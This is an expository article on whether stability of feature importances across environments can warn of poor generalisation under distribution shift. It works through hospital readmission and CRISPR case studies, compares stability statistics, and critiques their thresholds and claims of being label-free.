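# Feature-importance stability as a label-free test for poor generalisation under distribution shift

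## What the test claims and what data it needs

Feature-importance stability is the degree to which a machine-learning model, or a set of models for the same task, relies on the same inputs in different settings. Some researchers propose it as a test for poor generalisation, meaning bad predictions on data from a new setting. If a model relies on different inputs at a new hospital than it did at the first, they take this as a warning that it will predict poorly there. The test is attractive because it could give this warning before anyone knows the correct answers for the new hospital's patients.

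In *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders*, for example, Ren, Yoon and colleagues (2025) used records of more than 50,000 inpatient stays at four Boston hospitals in one health system. For each hospital, they built models that used age, sex, race, four diagnoses and length of stay to predict whether a patient would be readmitted within 30 days. One was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. In that model, each extra day of stay multiplied the odds of readmission by 0.981 at Massachusetts General Hospital and by 1.013 at Brigham and Women's Hospital. Ten extra days are therefore associated with odds about 17% lower at Massachusetts General and about 14% higher at Brigham and Women's (own calculation, from their figures). Length of stay had no detectable effect at McLean Hospital,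 the largest of the four.

A model trained at Massachusetts General would apply a length-of-stay rule that points the wrong way at Brigham and Women's. Across the study, models had an average F1-score of 0.661 at the hospital where they were trained and 0.616 elsewhere. (F1 combines the share of readmissions a model catches with the share of its alarms that are right; 1 is perfect.) The drop is modest, but the scores were poor even at the home hospital. Outside Massachusetts General, no logistic model had an AUROC above 0.6 on its own hospital's patients. (AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who was readmitted above a random patient who was not; 0.5 is guessing.)

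In *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing feature importance between settings as a general check before deployment. If the agreement collapses, they suggest retraining the model, redefining its labels or not deploying it. Their evidence comes from a single gene-perturbation task in human cells, and they acknowledge that they have not validated the diagnostic on other datasets.

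A label-free test would be useful because, to check a deployed diagnostic model properly, a hospital would have to follow individual patients through their whole episode of care. According to *One-class support vector machines for detecting population drift in deployed machine learning*, that could take several years and might require tests beyond standard care.

### Environments, labels and what can change

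An environment is a setting in which people collect data under one set of conditions: one hospital, one cell line, one date. The source environment supplies the training data, and the target environment is where someone means to use the model. Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments*, define an environment as a joint distribution of inputs x and outcome y. Any such distribution factors into two parts:

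P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

Two hospitals can differ in which patients they see, P(x), in the outcomes of patients with given characteristics, P(y | x), or in both.

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. For example, one hospital may have older patients than the others but the same outcomes at any given age and diagnosis. A standard remedy is to give more weight in training to the source cases that resemble target cases. Ren and colleagues weighted each source patient by the estimated odds that someone with those characteristics came from the target hospital, but the cross-hospital predictions did not improve. This result and the opposite signs on length of stay both suggest a difference in P(y | x), but neither proves it. If the true relationship is U-shaped and the patients of two hospitals sit mostly on different arms of the U, straight-line models fitted to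 each hospital will have opposite signs even under pure covariate shift (own observation).

The supervision mechanism is the process that produces the labels a model trains on, including the measurement and the labelling rules. Ren and colleagues count a readmission when the next inpatient stay in the health system's own records begins within 30 days, so a patient who is readmitted to a hospital outside the system is labelled "not readmitted". If Brigham and Women's patients go outside the system more often than McLean's do, P(y | x) will differ between the two hospitals even if their patients relapse at the same rate (own observation).

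An indirect or noisy stand-in for the quantity of interest is a weak label. Shoeibi and colleagues coin the term supervision drift for a difference in P(y | x) between environments when y is the weak label used for training:

P(y | x, c) ≠ P(y | x, c′)

where c and c′ are two environments. The inequality holds equally when the patients differ and when only the record-keeping does (own observation).

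Overfitting is a separate problem. A model overfits when it fits patterns peculiar to its training sample. These patterns would not recur in a new sample from the same environment, so the model performs badly there too. The term is also used more broadly. Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, use "local overfitting" to describe a model learning patterns that hold at one hospital but not at others. Those patterns may well recur in the same hospital's future patients, in which case learning them is not overfitting in the narrow sense.

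Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, distinguishes in-distribution generalisation, which is to new data from the process that produced the training data, from out-of-distribution generalisation, which is to data from any other process. He points out that nobody can solve the out-of-distribution problem without assumptions about the task. The stability test rests on the assumption that a model will predict worse if its reliance on its inputs changes.

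### Four measures of importance

A feature's importance is a number that measures how much a model's predictions depend on that feature. Four ways of measuring it are common.

- Coefficient magnitude is the absolute size of a feature's weight in a linear model, usually after rescaling the features to comparable units.
- Impurity importance, for decision trees, adds up how far the splits on a feature reduce the mixture of outcomes within the groups they create.
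- Permutation importance is the drop in accuracy when someone shuffles one feature's values among the cases and leaves the other features alone.
- A SHAP value is a feature's share of one prediction under the Shapley rule from game theory, which averages what the feature adds over all combinations of the other features; the mean absolute SHAP value over many cases then serves as its overall importance.

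A stability statistic summarises the similarity of two such sets of numbers as a single number. The differences it can detect depend on the importance measure used. Magnitudes, for instance, ignore the sign. On the log-odds scale, the length-of-stay weights at Massachusetts General and Brigham and Women's are about −0.019 and +0.013 (own calculation), and a comparison of magnitudes would treat them as similar small weights.

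### Three versions of the test

In a fixed-model comparison, a researcher trains one model on source data, freezes it, and explains its predictions on source inputs and on unlabelled target inputs. A difference between the two distributions of explanations is an explanation shift. *Explanation Shift* (2023) and a later thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), make this comparison with SHAP values. Both include a synthetic case in which the outcome is the product of two inputs plus noise. Tests on each input separately missed a change in the inputs' joint distribution, but tests on the SHAP values detected it.

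This version is label-free, in that it needs no labels from the target, but only with a suitable measure of importance. A frozen model's coefficients and impurity scores don't change with the data, so comparing them is pointless. Permutation importance does change, but measuring a drop in accuracy requires correct labels. SHAP values need only the model and the inputs, so when the model is frozen, a change confined to P(y | x) doesn't affect them. *Feature salience* (2026) objects more broadly that feature-attribution methods are not meant for detecting distribution shifts, and that a user who finds a suspect feature must still work out whether its link to the outcome will hold in production.

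A fixed-model comparison also has to beat simpler label-free checks. In *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) applied a kidney-injury model from one US health system to five others and compared only the distributions of the inputs. Their distance measure, computed on the source model's 13 most important features, had a correlation of 0.95 with the fall in AUROC. That figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because they chose 13 features to get the highest correlation on those few systems (own observation), and they needed labels at those systems to fit the line. Still, 16 of 18 variants with other source sites and model types reached correlations above 0.9.

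A refitted-model comparison trains a separate model in each environment and compares which features the models depend on. The Boston coefficients come from this kind of comparison, and Song and colleagues made another across their six health systems. Serum creatinine, age and body-mass index had similar importance across their refitted models, but many drugs and laboratory tests did not. Blood haemoglobin had opposite effects at two of the sites, although the article is inconsistent about which site had which effect. Some of the differences came from how the systems recorded data. The source model's second most important feature was one code for vancomycin solution, and no other system used that code because each recorded the drug at a different level of detail.

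Refitting requires labels from the target, so this version is not label-free. A researcher who has those labels could measure the source model's performance on the target directly (own observation). Song and colleagues could do this, and at one site the transported model reached an AUROC of 0.71 for any kidney injury, compared with 0.83 for the refitted one. Comparing importances then helps to explain a failure already known from the scores. The comparison could still serve as a warning if someone uses past environments, where labels exist, to judge how a model will perform in a future one.

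Shoeibi and colleagues intend their diagnostic for that use, and say it needs neither clean labels nor retraining. It does work with weak labels, so "no clean labels" is a fair description, but "label-free" is an overstatement. The claim about retraining is harder to reconcile with their use of coefficient magnitudes and tree impurity, since those cannot differ between environments unless someone fits a model in each (own observation). Their simpler check, which correlates each feature with the weak label in each environment, does avoid retraining.

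A circuit comparison tests whether a neural network uses the same circuit on inputs from both environments. A circuit is the part of the network's computation, drawn as a graph, that produces a given behaviour. The comparison needs no labels if the researcher judges each connection's importance by its effect on the network's output, but it needs labels for the target environment if the researcher uses the effect on accuracy.

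### Where the idea comes from

The test comes partly from statistical research on feature selection, which means choosing a few useful inputs out of many. Shoeibi and colleagues cite a paper from that field, Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown's *On the stability of feature selection algorithms* (2018), when they say that feature stability itself is not new. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) describes the field's methods as looking for consistency when a dataset is resampled or perturbed, without explicitly modelling differences between distributions. Instability of that sort is evidence about the selection procedure and the sample size. Concluding from it that a model will perform poorly at a second hospital requires a further argument.

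The test's other precursor is invariant prediction. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016) compared several environments to find causal predictors. Kuang and colleagues summarise the 2016 algorithm as a search for features given which the outcome has the same distribution in every training dataset. They add that such methods depend on how diverse those datasets are and cannot handle a shift that none of them contains. The methods also use outcomes from every environment. They look for a set of features x for which P(y | x) is constant, which is different from constant feature importance, because even when P(y | x) is the same at two hospitals, a risk factor that varies widely at one and hardly at all at the other will matter more to predictions at the first (own observation).

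### False alarms and misses

The test can go wrong by raising an alarm about a model that still works, or by raising none about a model that fails.

Comparing models' most important features can give a false alarm. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-center validation of machine learning model for preoperative prediction of postoperative mortality*, trained separate models at four South Korean hospitals, on 454,404 patients in all, to predict death within 30 days of an operation. The most important feature by SHAP value was albumin, a blood protein, at Seoul National University Hospital and Asan Medical Center, age at Ewha Womans University Medical Center, and prothrombin time, a clotting measure, at Boramae Hospital. Someone who compared these features would have advised against moving the Seoul National model to Ewha or Boramae. Yet it reached an AUROC of 0.941 at Ewha, against 0.956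 for Ewha's own model, and 0.908 at Boramae, against 0.916. On the area under the precision-recall curve, a stricter score when deaths are this rare, it fell further behind at Ewha (0.130 against 0.155) but beat Boramae's own model (0.180 against 0.142). The liver makes both albumin and prothrombin, so two models may well use one in place of the other and identify many of the same patients (own observation).

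*A temporal-evolving adaptive learning framework with integrated explainable AI* reports a series of models, each trained on a successive window of network-intrusion data, in which SHAP importances changed at window 3 and accuracy fell at window 5. The paper presents this gap as advance warning. But the experimenters introduced the drift artificially, and the paper counts windows 1 to 4 as pre-drift. The drift that later hurt accuracy therefore did not cause the change in importances at window 3, so that change was not a warning of it (own observation).

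Misses are just as easy to find, and there is one in the Boston hospital data. Ren and colleagues also trained random forests, which average many decision trees, and computed permutation importance for each. Length of stay ranked first at all four hospitals, so a check on the top feature would have passed every pair, including Massachusetts General and Brigham and Women's, where the logistic coefficients have opposite signs. Comparing the sizes of the importances would have flagged that pair, since shuffling length of stay reduced accuracy by 0.175 for the Massachusetts General forest and by only 0.008 for the Brigham and Women's forest. But it would also have flagged McLean, where the drop was 0.029, a sixth of the Massachusetts General figure, even though the McLean forest, applied to Massachusetts General patients, had an AUROC nearly identical to that of Massachusetts General's own forest.

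## How stability between environments is computed

To calculate how stable a model's feature importances are, a researcher chooses an importance measure, computes one vector of importances per environment, puts the vectors on a common scale and compares them. Choices at any of these steps can change the result.

### From a model to two vectors

The importance measure has to be the same in both environments. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation tools, and 24 said that importance values from different methods are not directly comparable. Comparing one hospital's regression coefficients with another's SHAP values would mostly measure the difference between the two methods.

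*Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (Gan, Zikry and Allen, 2025) sums each feature's scores over all the training cases for methods that explain single predictions, such as SHAP. If the scores are signed, the total depends on whether the researcher drops the signs before or after summing. A feature that adds 0.3 to half of the predictions and subtracts 0.3 from the other half has a total of zero if the signs are dropped after summing, but may be the most important feature if they are dropped before (own example).

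Ranking involves a similar choice. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, considers both ranking the regions within each image and then averaging the ranks, and averaging first and then ranking. The two procedures can give opposite results. Suppose feature a has an importance of 10 in one case and 0.1 in four others, while feature b has 1 in all five. Feature a has the higher average importance, 2.08 against 1, but b has the better average rank because it ranks first in four of the five cases (own example).

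To normalise a vector, the researcher divides each entry by the sum of the absolute values, so that the sizes add up to 1. Shoeibi and colleagues define their importance vectors this way in the theoretical part of their paper. Normalising discards how strongly the model relies on the features overall. If two models have accuracy drops of (0.10, 0.05) and (0.002, 0.001), both vectors become (0.67, 0.33), although the second model hardly uses either feature (own example).

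Linear coefficients also need a common unit. Suppose a model gives age a weight of 0.02 per year. If a researcher standardises age separately at each hospital, that weight becomes 0.4 where the standard deviation of age is 20 years and 0.1 where it is 5 (own calculation). The importance then differs fourfold between the hospitals, even though the model's rule is the same at both. Using the source hospital's standard deviation for both avoids this.

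### Five statistics on one example

Suppose a researcher now has these normalised importances for five features. The example is invented, and all calculations from it are own calculations.

| Feature | Importance in A | Rank in A | Importance in B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.10 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.30 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 3 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 4 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 5 | 0.20 | 3 |

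**Spearman rank correlation** compares the two orders. For d features without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ (Rᵢ − R′ᵢ)² / [d(d² − 1)]

where Rᵢ and R′ᵢ are feature i's ranks in the two environments. It runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. The squared rank differences here add up to 18, so ρ = 1 − 108/120 = 0.10. A close relative, Kendall's τ, takes the pairs of features that have the same order in both environments, subtracts the pairs that have opposite orders, and divides by the number of pairs. Five pairs agree and five disagree, so τ is 0.

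Researchers usually rank features by the absolute value of their importance, so the correlation ignores signs. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a separate measure that counts the top features whose signs agree.

Spearman correlation also ignores the size of the gaps between importances. The vectors (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) and (0.35, 0.33, 0.32) have a rank correlation of 1, although the first model relies almost entirely on one feature and the second relies on all three about equally. This is a problem for a theorem by Shoeibi and colleagues, which bounds the loss of predictive performance by the rank correlation. Their proof assumes that two models with similar rankings give similar weight to the features whose link with the outcome is the same everywhere. If those are the second and third features, their combined weight is 0.03 in the first model and 0.65 in the second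 (own counterexample). However, the paper presents its theory as intuition under simplified assumptions, not as a guarantee.

**Top-k overlap**, or the Jaccard index, compares only the sets of the k most important features, Aₖ and Bₖ:

Jₖ = |Aₖ ∩ Bₖ| / |Aₖ ∪ Bₖ|

The top two features are {1, 2} in A and {2, 3} in B. The sets share one of three distinct features, so J₂ = 1/3. Krishna and colleagues divide the number of shared features by k instead, which gives 1/2 for the same sets, so a reader needs to know which version a paper uses. Both versions ignore the order within the top k and everything below it. Gan and colleagues also use average overlap, the mean of the shared fraction at every depth from 1 to k, which gives more weight to the highest-ranked features and equals 0.25 here for k = 2.

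The Jaccard index depends heavily on k, partly because larger sets overlap more by chance. As k goes from 1 to 4, the index in the example rises from 0 to 0.33, 0.50 and 0.60, while randomly chosen sets of the same sizes would average 0.20, 0.30, 0.46 and 0.68. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) corrects for this by reporting lift over chance, where 1 is the chance level. The example's top-2 overlap has a lift of only 1.11.

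**Cosine similarity** treats the importances as two arrows and measures the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² · √Σ bᵢ²)

The cosine similarity of A and B is 0.1895/0.2654, or about 0.71. Cosine ignores the vectors' overall size, and small importances barely affect it. It cannot fall below 0 when no importance is negative, so unrelated vectors can easily have a fairly high cosine. Subtracting each vector's average before taking the cosine gives Pearson's correlation, which is −0.16 for A and B.

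**Total variation distance** is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(a, b) = ½ Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

The distance between A and B is 0.37, so 37% of the total importance would have to move between features to turn one vector into the other. The distance is 0 for identical vectors and 1 for vectors with no feature in common. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) and *Where and When* (2021) use it to measure changes in a model's outputs, but it works equally well on importances that add up to 1. It ignores rank, so the two three-feature vectors above are 0.62 apart even though their rank correlation is 1.

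**The chance-corrected measure** comes from Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*. It takes M sets of selected features, such as the top k from each of M vectors. Let p̂_f be the fraction of sets that contain feature f, and k̄ the average size of a set. Then

s_f² = M/(M − 1) · p̂_f(1 − p̂_f)

Φ̂ = 1 − [(1/d) Σ s_f²] / [(k̄/d)(1 − k̄/d)]

The variance s_f² is zero when every set contains the feature or none does. The denominator is the average variance expected for random sets, so Φ̂ is 1 when all the sets are identical and averages 0 under random selection. For the top two features in A and B, features 1 and 3 each appear in only one of the two sets and have a variance of 0.5, while the other variances are zero. The numerator is therefore 0.20, the denominator is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and Φ̂ is 0.17. At k = 4, where the Jaccard index reaches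 0.60, Φ̂ drops to −0.25.

Correction for chance is one of five properties that Nogueira and colleagues require. The others are that the measure should:

- allow sets of different sizes;
- fall whenever the variances rise;
- have fixed bounds;
- reach its maximum only when all the sets are identical.

None of the 15 earlier measures that they examined had all five.

The new measure still does not account for importances, signs or the order within each set. It also counts a swap between two closely related features as a full disagreement, as it would for the albumin and clotting measures at the South Korean hospitals. Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues (2019), who include the new measure's three inventors, address correlated features in *On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations*.

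The next table sets each result beside its average over all 120 ways of shuffling B's importances among the five features.

| Statistic | A against B | Average after shuffling B |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.10 | 0 |
| Top-2 Jaccard | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Total variation distance | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Φ̂ for the top two | 0.17 | 0 |

Compared with the shuffled averages, all five statistics show that A and B are about as similar as two vectors matched at random, and slightly less similar on cosine and total variation. Without that baseline, the conclusion would depend on the statistic. A cosine of 0.71 suggests that the model relies on much the same features in both environments, while a Spearman correlation of 0.10 suggests that it does not. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) makes the related point that detecting variation between repeated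 SHAP runs on one model depends on the metric and the baseline.

### Too few features, or too many

With two features, a rank correlation can only be +1, when the same feature ranks first in both environments, or −1, when it does not. Two random orders agree half the time. Shoeibi and colleagues use two features, a transcript's expression level and its percentile rank within the sample, and acknowledge that the correlation then shows only which feature ranks higher. Yet they report the agreement of SHAP rankings as "High" between cell lines and "Moderate" between dates, without numbers. A single comparison of two features cannot give a moderate correlation, although an average over several comparisons could (own observation). Their main table of stability results avoids this problem because it uses a different statistic, the change in each feature's correlation with the weak label.

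Even with a few more features, two environments can rank them similarly by chance. Three features fall in the same order by chance one time in six. With five, a Spearman correlation must be at least 0.9 to have less than a 5% probability of arising by chance (own calculations). The 0.10 in the worked example is far below that.

A long list has the opposite defect, because most of the ranks belong to features that hardly matter, and those features can dominate the correlation. Suppose a model has 100 features, five of which account for nearly all the importance and keep the same top five ranks in both environments. The other 95 have tiny importances, and noise shuffles their order. The expected Spearman correlation is only 0.14. Now suppose the 95 importances are exactly zero in both environments, as they can be in models that drop features altogether, and the top five appear in reverse order.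 Because the 95 ties count as agreement, the correlation is 0.998 (own calculations).

*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) illustrates the problem with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." Two explanation methods give "great" importances of 1.00 and 0.80. Both give the other six words importances between 0.01 and 0.06, but rank them in opposite orders. Kendall's τ is −0.43, while Pearson's correlation is 0.99. The paper recommends Pearson's correlation, partly because it gave consistently higher agreement between explanation methods on real text.

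However, a higher agreement score is weak evidence for a statistic, because Pearson correlation and Kendall's τ are on different scales. For normally distributed data, a Pearson correlation of 0.78 corresponds to a τ of about 0.57, and one of 0.94 to a τ of about 0.78 (own calculation). For one pair of methods applied to a recurrent network, the paper reports a Pearson correlation of 0.78 and a τ of 0.62 on short film snippets, so these results show no sign that trivial words lowered τ. On whole film reviews, which have many more words, the figures were 0.94 and 0.68. Noisy ranks may well explain some of the gap between this τ and the converted value of 0.78. In the paper's other model, a transformer, τ was below the value converted from the Pearson correlation on all four datasets for this pair of methods.

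Noise in the ranks also makes a low correlation hard to interpret. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) proves that, if the expected covariance between two sets of ranks is not negative, the expected Spearman correlation is lowest when that covariance is zero. Pure noise has an expected covariance of zero. A correlation near zero could therefore mean that the model relies on different features in the target environment, or only that the importance estimates are noisy.

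Pearson's correlation becomes unstable when the importances are nearly equal, as *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) explains. For example, the vectors (0.21, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.19) and (0.19, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.21) have a Pearson correlation of −1 but a total variation distance of only 0.02 (own example).

### Refitted models and a fixed model

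All of these statistics can be computed on importance vectors from refitted models or from one fixed model, but the result means something different in each case. If φ(f, D) denotes the importances of model f on data D, a refitted-model comparison is between φ(f_A, D_A) and φ(f_B, D_B), and a fixed-model comparison is between φ(f_A, D_A) and φ(f_A, D_B).

A linear model shows what the fixed version responds to. If the features are independent, the SHAP value of feature j is

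φⱼ(x) = wⱼ(xⱼ − mⱼ)

where wⱼ is the feature's weight and mⱼ its average in some reference data. The mean absolute SHAP value is therefore |wⱼ| times the feature's average distance from mⱼ. Take weights of 2 and 1 and an average distance of 1 for both features, which gives normalised importances of 0.67 and 0.33. If the second feature's average distance is 4 in the target environment, the importances become 0.33 and 0.67. The ranking has reversed, even though the model is the same and its rule may still be correct (own example).

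If only P(y | x) changes, however, the fixed model's SHAP values stay the same. If the correct weight for the first feature were −2 in the target instead of 2, we could detect the reversal only by refitting the model there and comparing signed importances.

Importance also depends on the reference data. If every patient in the target is ten years older, age gains importance when mⱼ comes from the source, but not when the researcher recalculates mⱼ from the target. A researcher with labels from both environments could also compare φ(f_A, D_B) with φ(f_B, D_B), which isolates the difference between the models by using the same data for both (own suggestion). That difference still includes noise from fitting the two models to finite samples.

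A fixed model yields an explanation for each case, so researchers don't have to reduce each environment to one vector. Some tests train a classifier to distinguish source SHAP values from target ones, and others compare feature rankings using NDCG, a score that gives more weight to the top ranks. Circuits are graphs, so comparing them calls for graph kernels, functions that score how similar two graphs are.

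*Feature Bagging Provides Stability* (Ma and Sun, 2026) defines "feature instability" as the average squared change in a model's predictions after removing one feature and refitting. Despite the similar name, this quantity measures a learning algorithm's sensitivity to its list of features within a single dataset and does not compare two environments.

### Why no threshold works everywhere

Researchers disagree on which cut-offs to use. Nogueira and colleagues call values of Φ̂ below 0.40 poor and values above 0.75 excellent, using a scale from research on agreement between human raters. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* uses cut-offs of 0.50 and 0.75 for a different statistic, the share of the total variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) uses four thresholds,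 30, 40, 50 and 60%, to judge whether an attack on an explanation has succeeded. The worked example's top-2 Jaccard index of 33% falls between the 30% and 40% thresholds.

No single cutoff could work for all these statistics, because their chance levels differ so much. A cosine of 0.71 was slightly below chance in the example, while a Φ̂ of 0.71 would be far above chance. Even for one statistic, the chance level or the spread of chance results varies with the number of features and, for top-k overlap, with k.

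The amount of noise also differs between problems. The rank correlation between importances from two samples of the same hospital's patients is the reliability ceiling. If it is only 0.60, a correlation of 0.55 between two hospitals is little cause for concern, but if it is 0.95, the same 0.55 is a marked drop (own example).

Nogueira and colleagues provide a confidence interval for Φ̂, but its theory assumes that the number of feature sets, M, is large. Two environments with one set each give M = 2, which is far too few. A researcher can instead draw many bootstrap samples (random resamples of the same data) within each environment and calculate Φ̂ and its interval from the resulting feature sets. This measures how repeatable the selection is within that environment, but not how well the two environments agree (own observation).

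Even with a precise estimate, a researcher cannot tell how much instability a model can have before its performance suffers, because that depends on which features gain or lose importance. To set a threshold linked to accuracy, the researcher needs enough labelled past environments to fit the relationship between stability and performance on some and check it on others (own suggestion).

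## A CRISPR study: transfer between cell lines and failure over time

Shoeibi and colleagues have only three environments, too few to fit a threshold of that kind, so they check whether stability is higher where performance is better. In their data, predictions transferred fairly well between two cell lines, where the relationship between inputs and labels was similar, but failed between two dates, where that relationship differed.

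### The cells, the label and the two features

When a cell uses a gene, it makes RNA copies of it, called transcripts. Cas13d is a bacterial enzyme that cuts RNA. Researchers add a short guide RNA that matches a chosen transcript and leads the enzyme to it. The level of that transcript then falls, which biologists call a knockdown. According to *CRISPR–Cas13*, a review of the method, the variant RfxCas13d is highly effective in cells and doesn't need any particular sequence next to its target.

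A guide's efficacy is how much it reduces its target, which researchers can measure directly. In *A high-fidelity CRISPR-Cas13 system improves abnormalities associated with C9ORF72-linked ALS/FTD*, researchers tested 15 guides on a light-producing protein whose level falls when the guide works. All 15 reduced it by more than 75% within three days. Most also reduced a second protein they were not meant to affect.

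Shoeibi and colleagues have no such measurements. They use public RNA-sequencing data, which give an estimated level for every transcript in a sample, and build a weak label from those levels. The data cover HEK293FT cells, which come from human embryonic kidney, at two and seven days after the laboratory switched on the enzyme, and K562 cells, which come from a leukaemia, at two days. For each of 251,955 transcripts the label is

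yᵢ = (response of transcript i on Day 7) − (response of transcript i on Day 2)

with both responses taken from HEK293FT cells. They compute this list of labels once and use it everywhere, so a model trained on the leukaemia cells learns to predict a change in the kidney cells. Keeping the target fixed means that a fall in performance can't come from a new definition of the label.

The label is an imprecise measure of efficacy, though. It compares cells on two dates rather than cells with and without a guide, so it also includes the effect of anything else that changed the cells' expression over those five days (own observation). The dataset titles include the enzyme but no guide. According to the titles, the laboratory sequenced messenger RNA on Day 2 and total RNA on Day 7, so the comparison also includes a change of method.

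The models take two features as input. One is log expression, the logarithm of a transcript's abundance in transcripts per million. The other is the transcript's percentile rank within its sample, where 0.9 means it is more abundant than 90% of the others. Within a sample, the second feature is a monotone transform of the first, so both put the transcripts in the same order. Shoeibi and colleagues left out the guide's sequence and the RNA's structure to keep the task simple.

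### Performance in the three settings

Each model trains in one environment and is tested without adaptation. In the in-domain setting, a model trains on 80% of the transcripts in HEK293FT Day 2 and predicts the labels of the other 20%. In the cross-cell-line setting, it trains on K562 Day 2 and is tested on HEK293FT Day 2. In the temporal setting, it trains on HEK293FT Day 2 and is tested on HEK293FT Day 7.

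The main model is ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights. The others are a random forest and XGBoost, which adds decision trees one at a time, fitting each to the remaining errors. In the table, R² compares a model's squared error with the squared error from predicting the average label for every transcript. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than predicting the average, and a negative value is worse. The table also gives ρ, the Spearman rank correlation between predicted and actual labels.

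| Setting | Ridge R² | Ridge ρ | XGBoost R² | XGBoost ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 0.356 | 0.442 | 0.377 | 0.386 |
| Across cell lines | 0.331 | 0.399 | 0.340 | 0.393 |
| Over time | −0.145 | 0.008 | −0.155 | 0.056 |

Both models perform slightly worse across cell lines, except that XGBoost's rank correlation rises slightly. Both fail over time. On Day 7, ridge's squared error is about 15% larger than the error from always predicting the average (own calculation). XGBoost's mean absolute error is almost the same across cell lines (0.170) as in-domain (0.171), but rises to 0.225 over time.

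The ridge figures are somewhat uncertain. The second and third rows come from a table of attempted remedies that does not name its model, but the model is almost certainly ridge because its in-domain scores, 0.359 and 0.444, are so close to ridge's. However, in the text on cross-cell-line results, Shoeibi and colleagues put ridge at about 0.45 on both measures. That R² would be higher than the in-domain one, although the same passage describes a decline (own observation). The abstract gives a rank correlation of about 0.40, which agrees with the table.

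The random forest did worse between cell lines, with an R² of about 0.30 but a rank correlation of only about 0.08. A model can get this combination if it predicts a few large responses roughly right but puts the many small ones in the wrong order (own observation). Over time, its R² was negative and its rank correlation was near zero, as with the other two models.

The forest's result is a problem for a stability test because the forest was already nearly useless for ranking transcripts in the second cell line, where Shoeibi and colleagues describe the features as relatively stable. Ridge did far better with the same features and labels. A statistic computed from features and labels alone takes the same value for both models, so it could not have distinguished between them (own observation).

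The paper describes a split between training and test transcripts only for the in-domain setting. In the other two settings, the training and test sets apparently contain the same transcripts with the same labels, and only the feature values differ. This probably matters little for ridge, which has two weights and can't memorise a quarter of a million labels (own observation).

### The feature-label correlations

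The main stability result does not use the models at all. Shoeibi and colleagues compute the Spearman correlation between each feature and the weak label in each environment. For log expression it is:

- −0.282 in K562 cells on Day 2;
- −0.468 in HEK293FT cells on Day 2;
- −0.001 in HEK293FT cells on Day 7.

Transcripts with high expression on Day 2 tended to have low labels, while Day 7 expression had no monotone relationship with the label. Some negative correlation on Day 2 is expected because the label subtracts the Day 2 response. The stability statistic, the absolute difference between two environments, is 0.186 between the cell lines and 0.468 between the dates.

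The first difference (0.186) is smaller than the second (0.468), but calling it stable overstates the result. The correlation is 40% weaker in K562 cells than in HEK293FT cells (own calculation). Shoeibi and colleagues set no cut-off that would separate the two differences, and one pair of cell lines and one pair of dates would hardly be enough to set one.

The percentile rank gives the same three correlations to the last digit. Shoeibi and colleagues take this as a sign that the instability comes from the supervision and not from the choice of feature. But because the two features have the same order, the correlations would be identical whatever had caused the change (own observation). Shoeibi and colleagues make nearly this point when they compare models trained on one feature at a time. There they treat Spearman's correlation as uninformative and rely on R² and absolute error. Log expression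 does better than the percentile rank on these measures, and using both features together adds little or nothing.

This statistic is not label-free, because it needs the weak label of every transcript in the target environment. In this study, those labels also require Day 7 data, so nobody could have used the statistic on Day 2 to predict the failure on Day 7. Comparing past environments might still help predict failure in a future one, but these data cannot test that because they contain only one change of date.

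With so few features, the stability statistic is also nearly the same as the model's score on the weak labels. For example, a linear model might use only log expression and learn that higher expression goes with a lower label. Its predictions then follow the reverse order of the expression values, so their rank correlation with the labels is the feature-label correlation with the sign changed. This rank correlation is 0.001 on HEK293FT Day 7 and 0.468 on HEK293FT Day 2, whether the model trained on kidney or leukaemia cells (own calculation).

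For this simple model, the collapse of the correlation on Day 7 is therefore the failure itself, measured before fitting anything, and not independent evidence of it. The difference of 0.186 between the cell lines has no effect on how well the model ranks transcripts in the second cell line. Ridge with both features can behave slightly differently, because a weighted sum of the two need not rise or fall steadily with expression, but its temporal score of 0.008 is close to 0.001.

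The same reasoning gives a baseline that the models fail to beat. Sorting the HEK293FT Day 2 transcripts from least to most expressed gives a rank correlation of 0.468 with the label, against 0.442 for ridge in-domain and 0.399 for ridge from K562 (own comparison; the in-domain score comes from a fifth of the transcripts). This shows how little there is in the task for a model to rely on. It is not a fault in the fitting, which reduces squared error rather than ranking transcripts.

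### What the importance ranking adds

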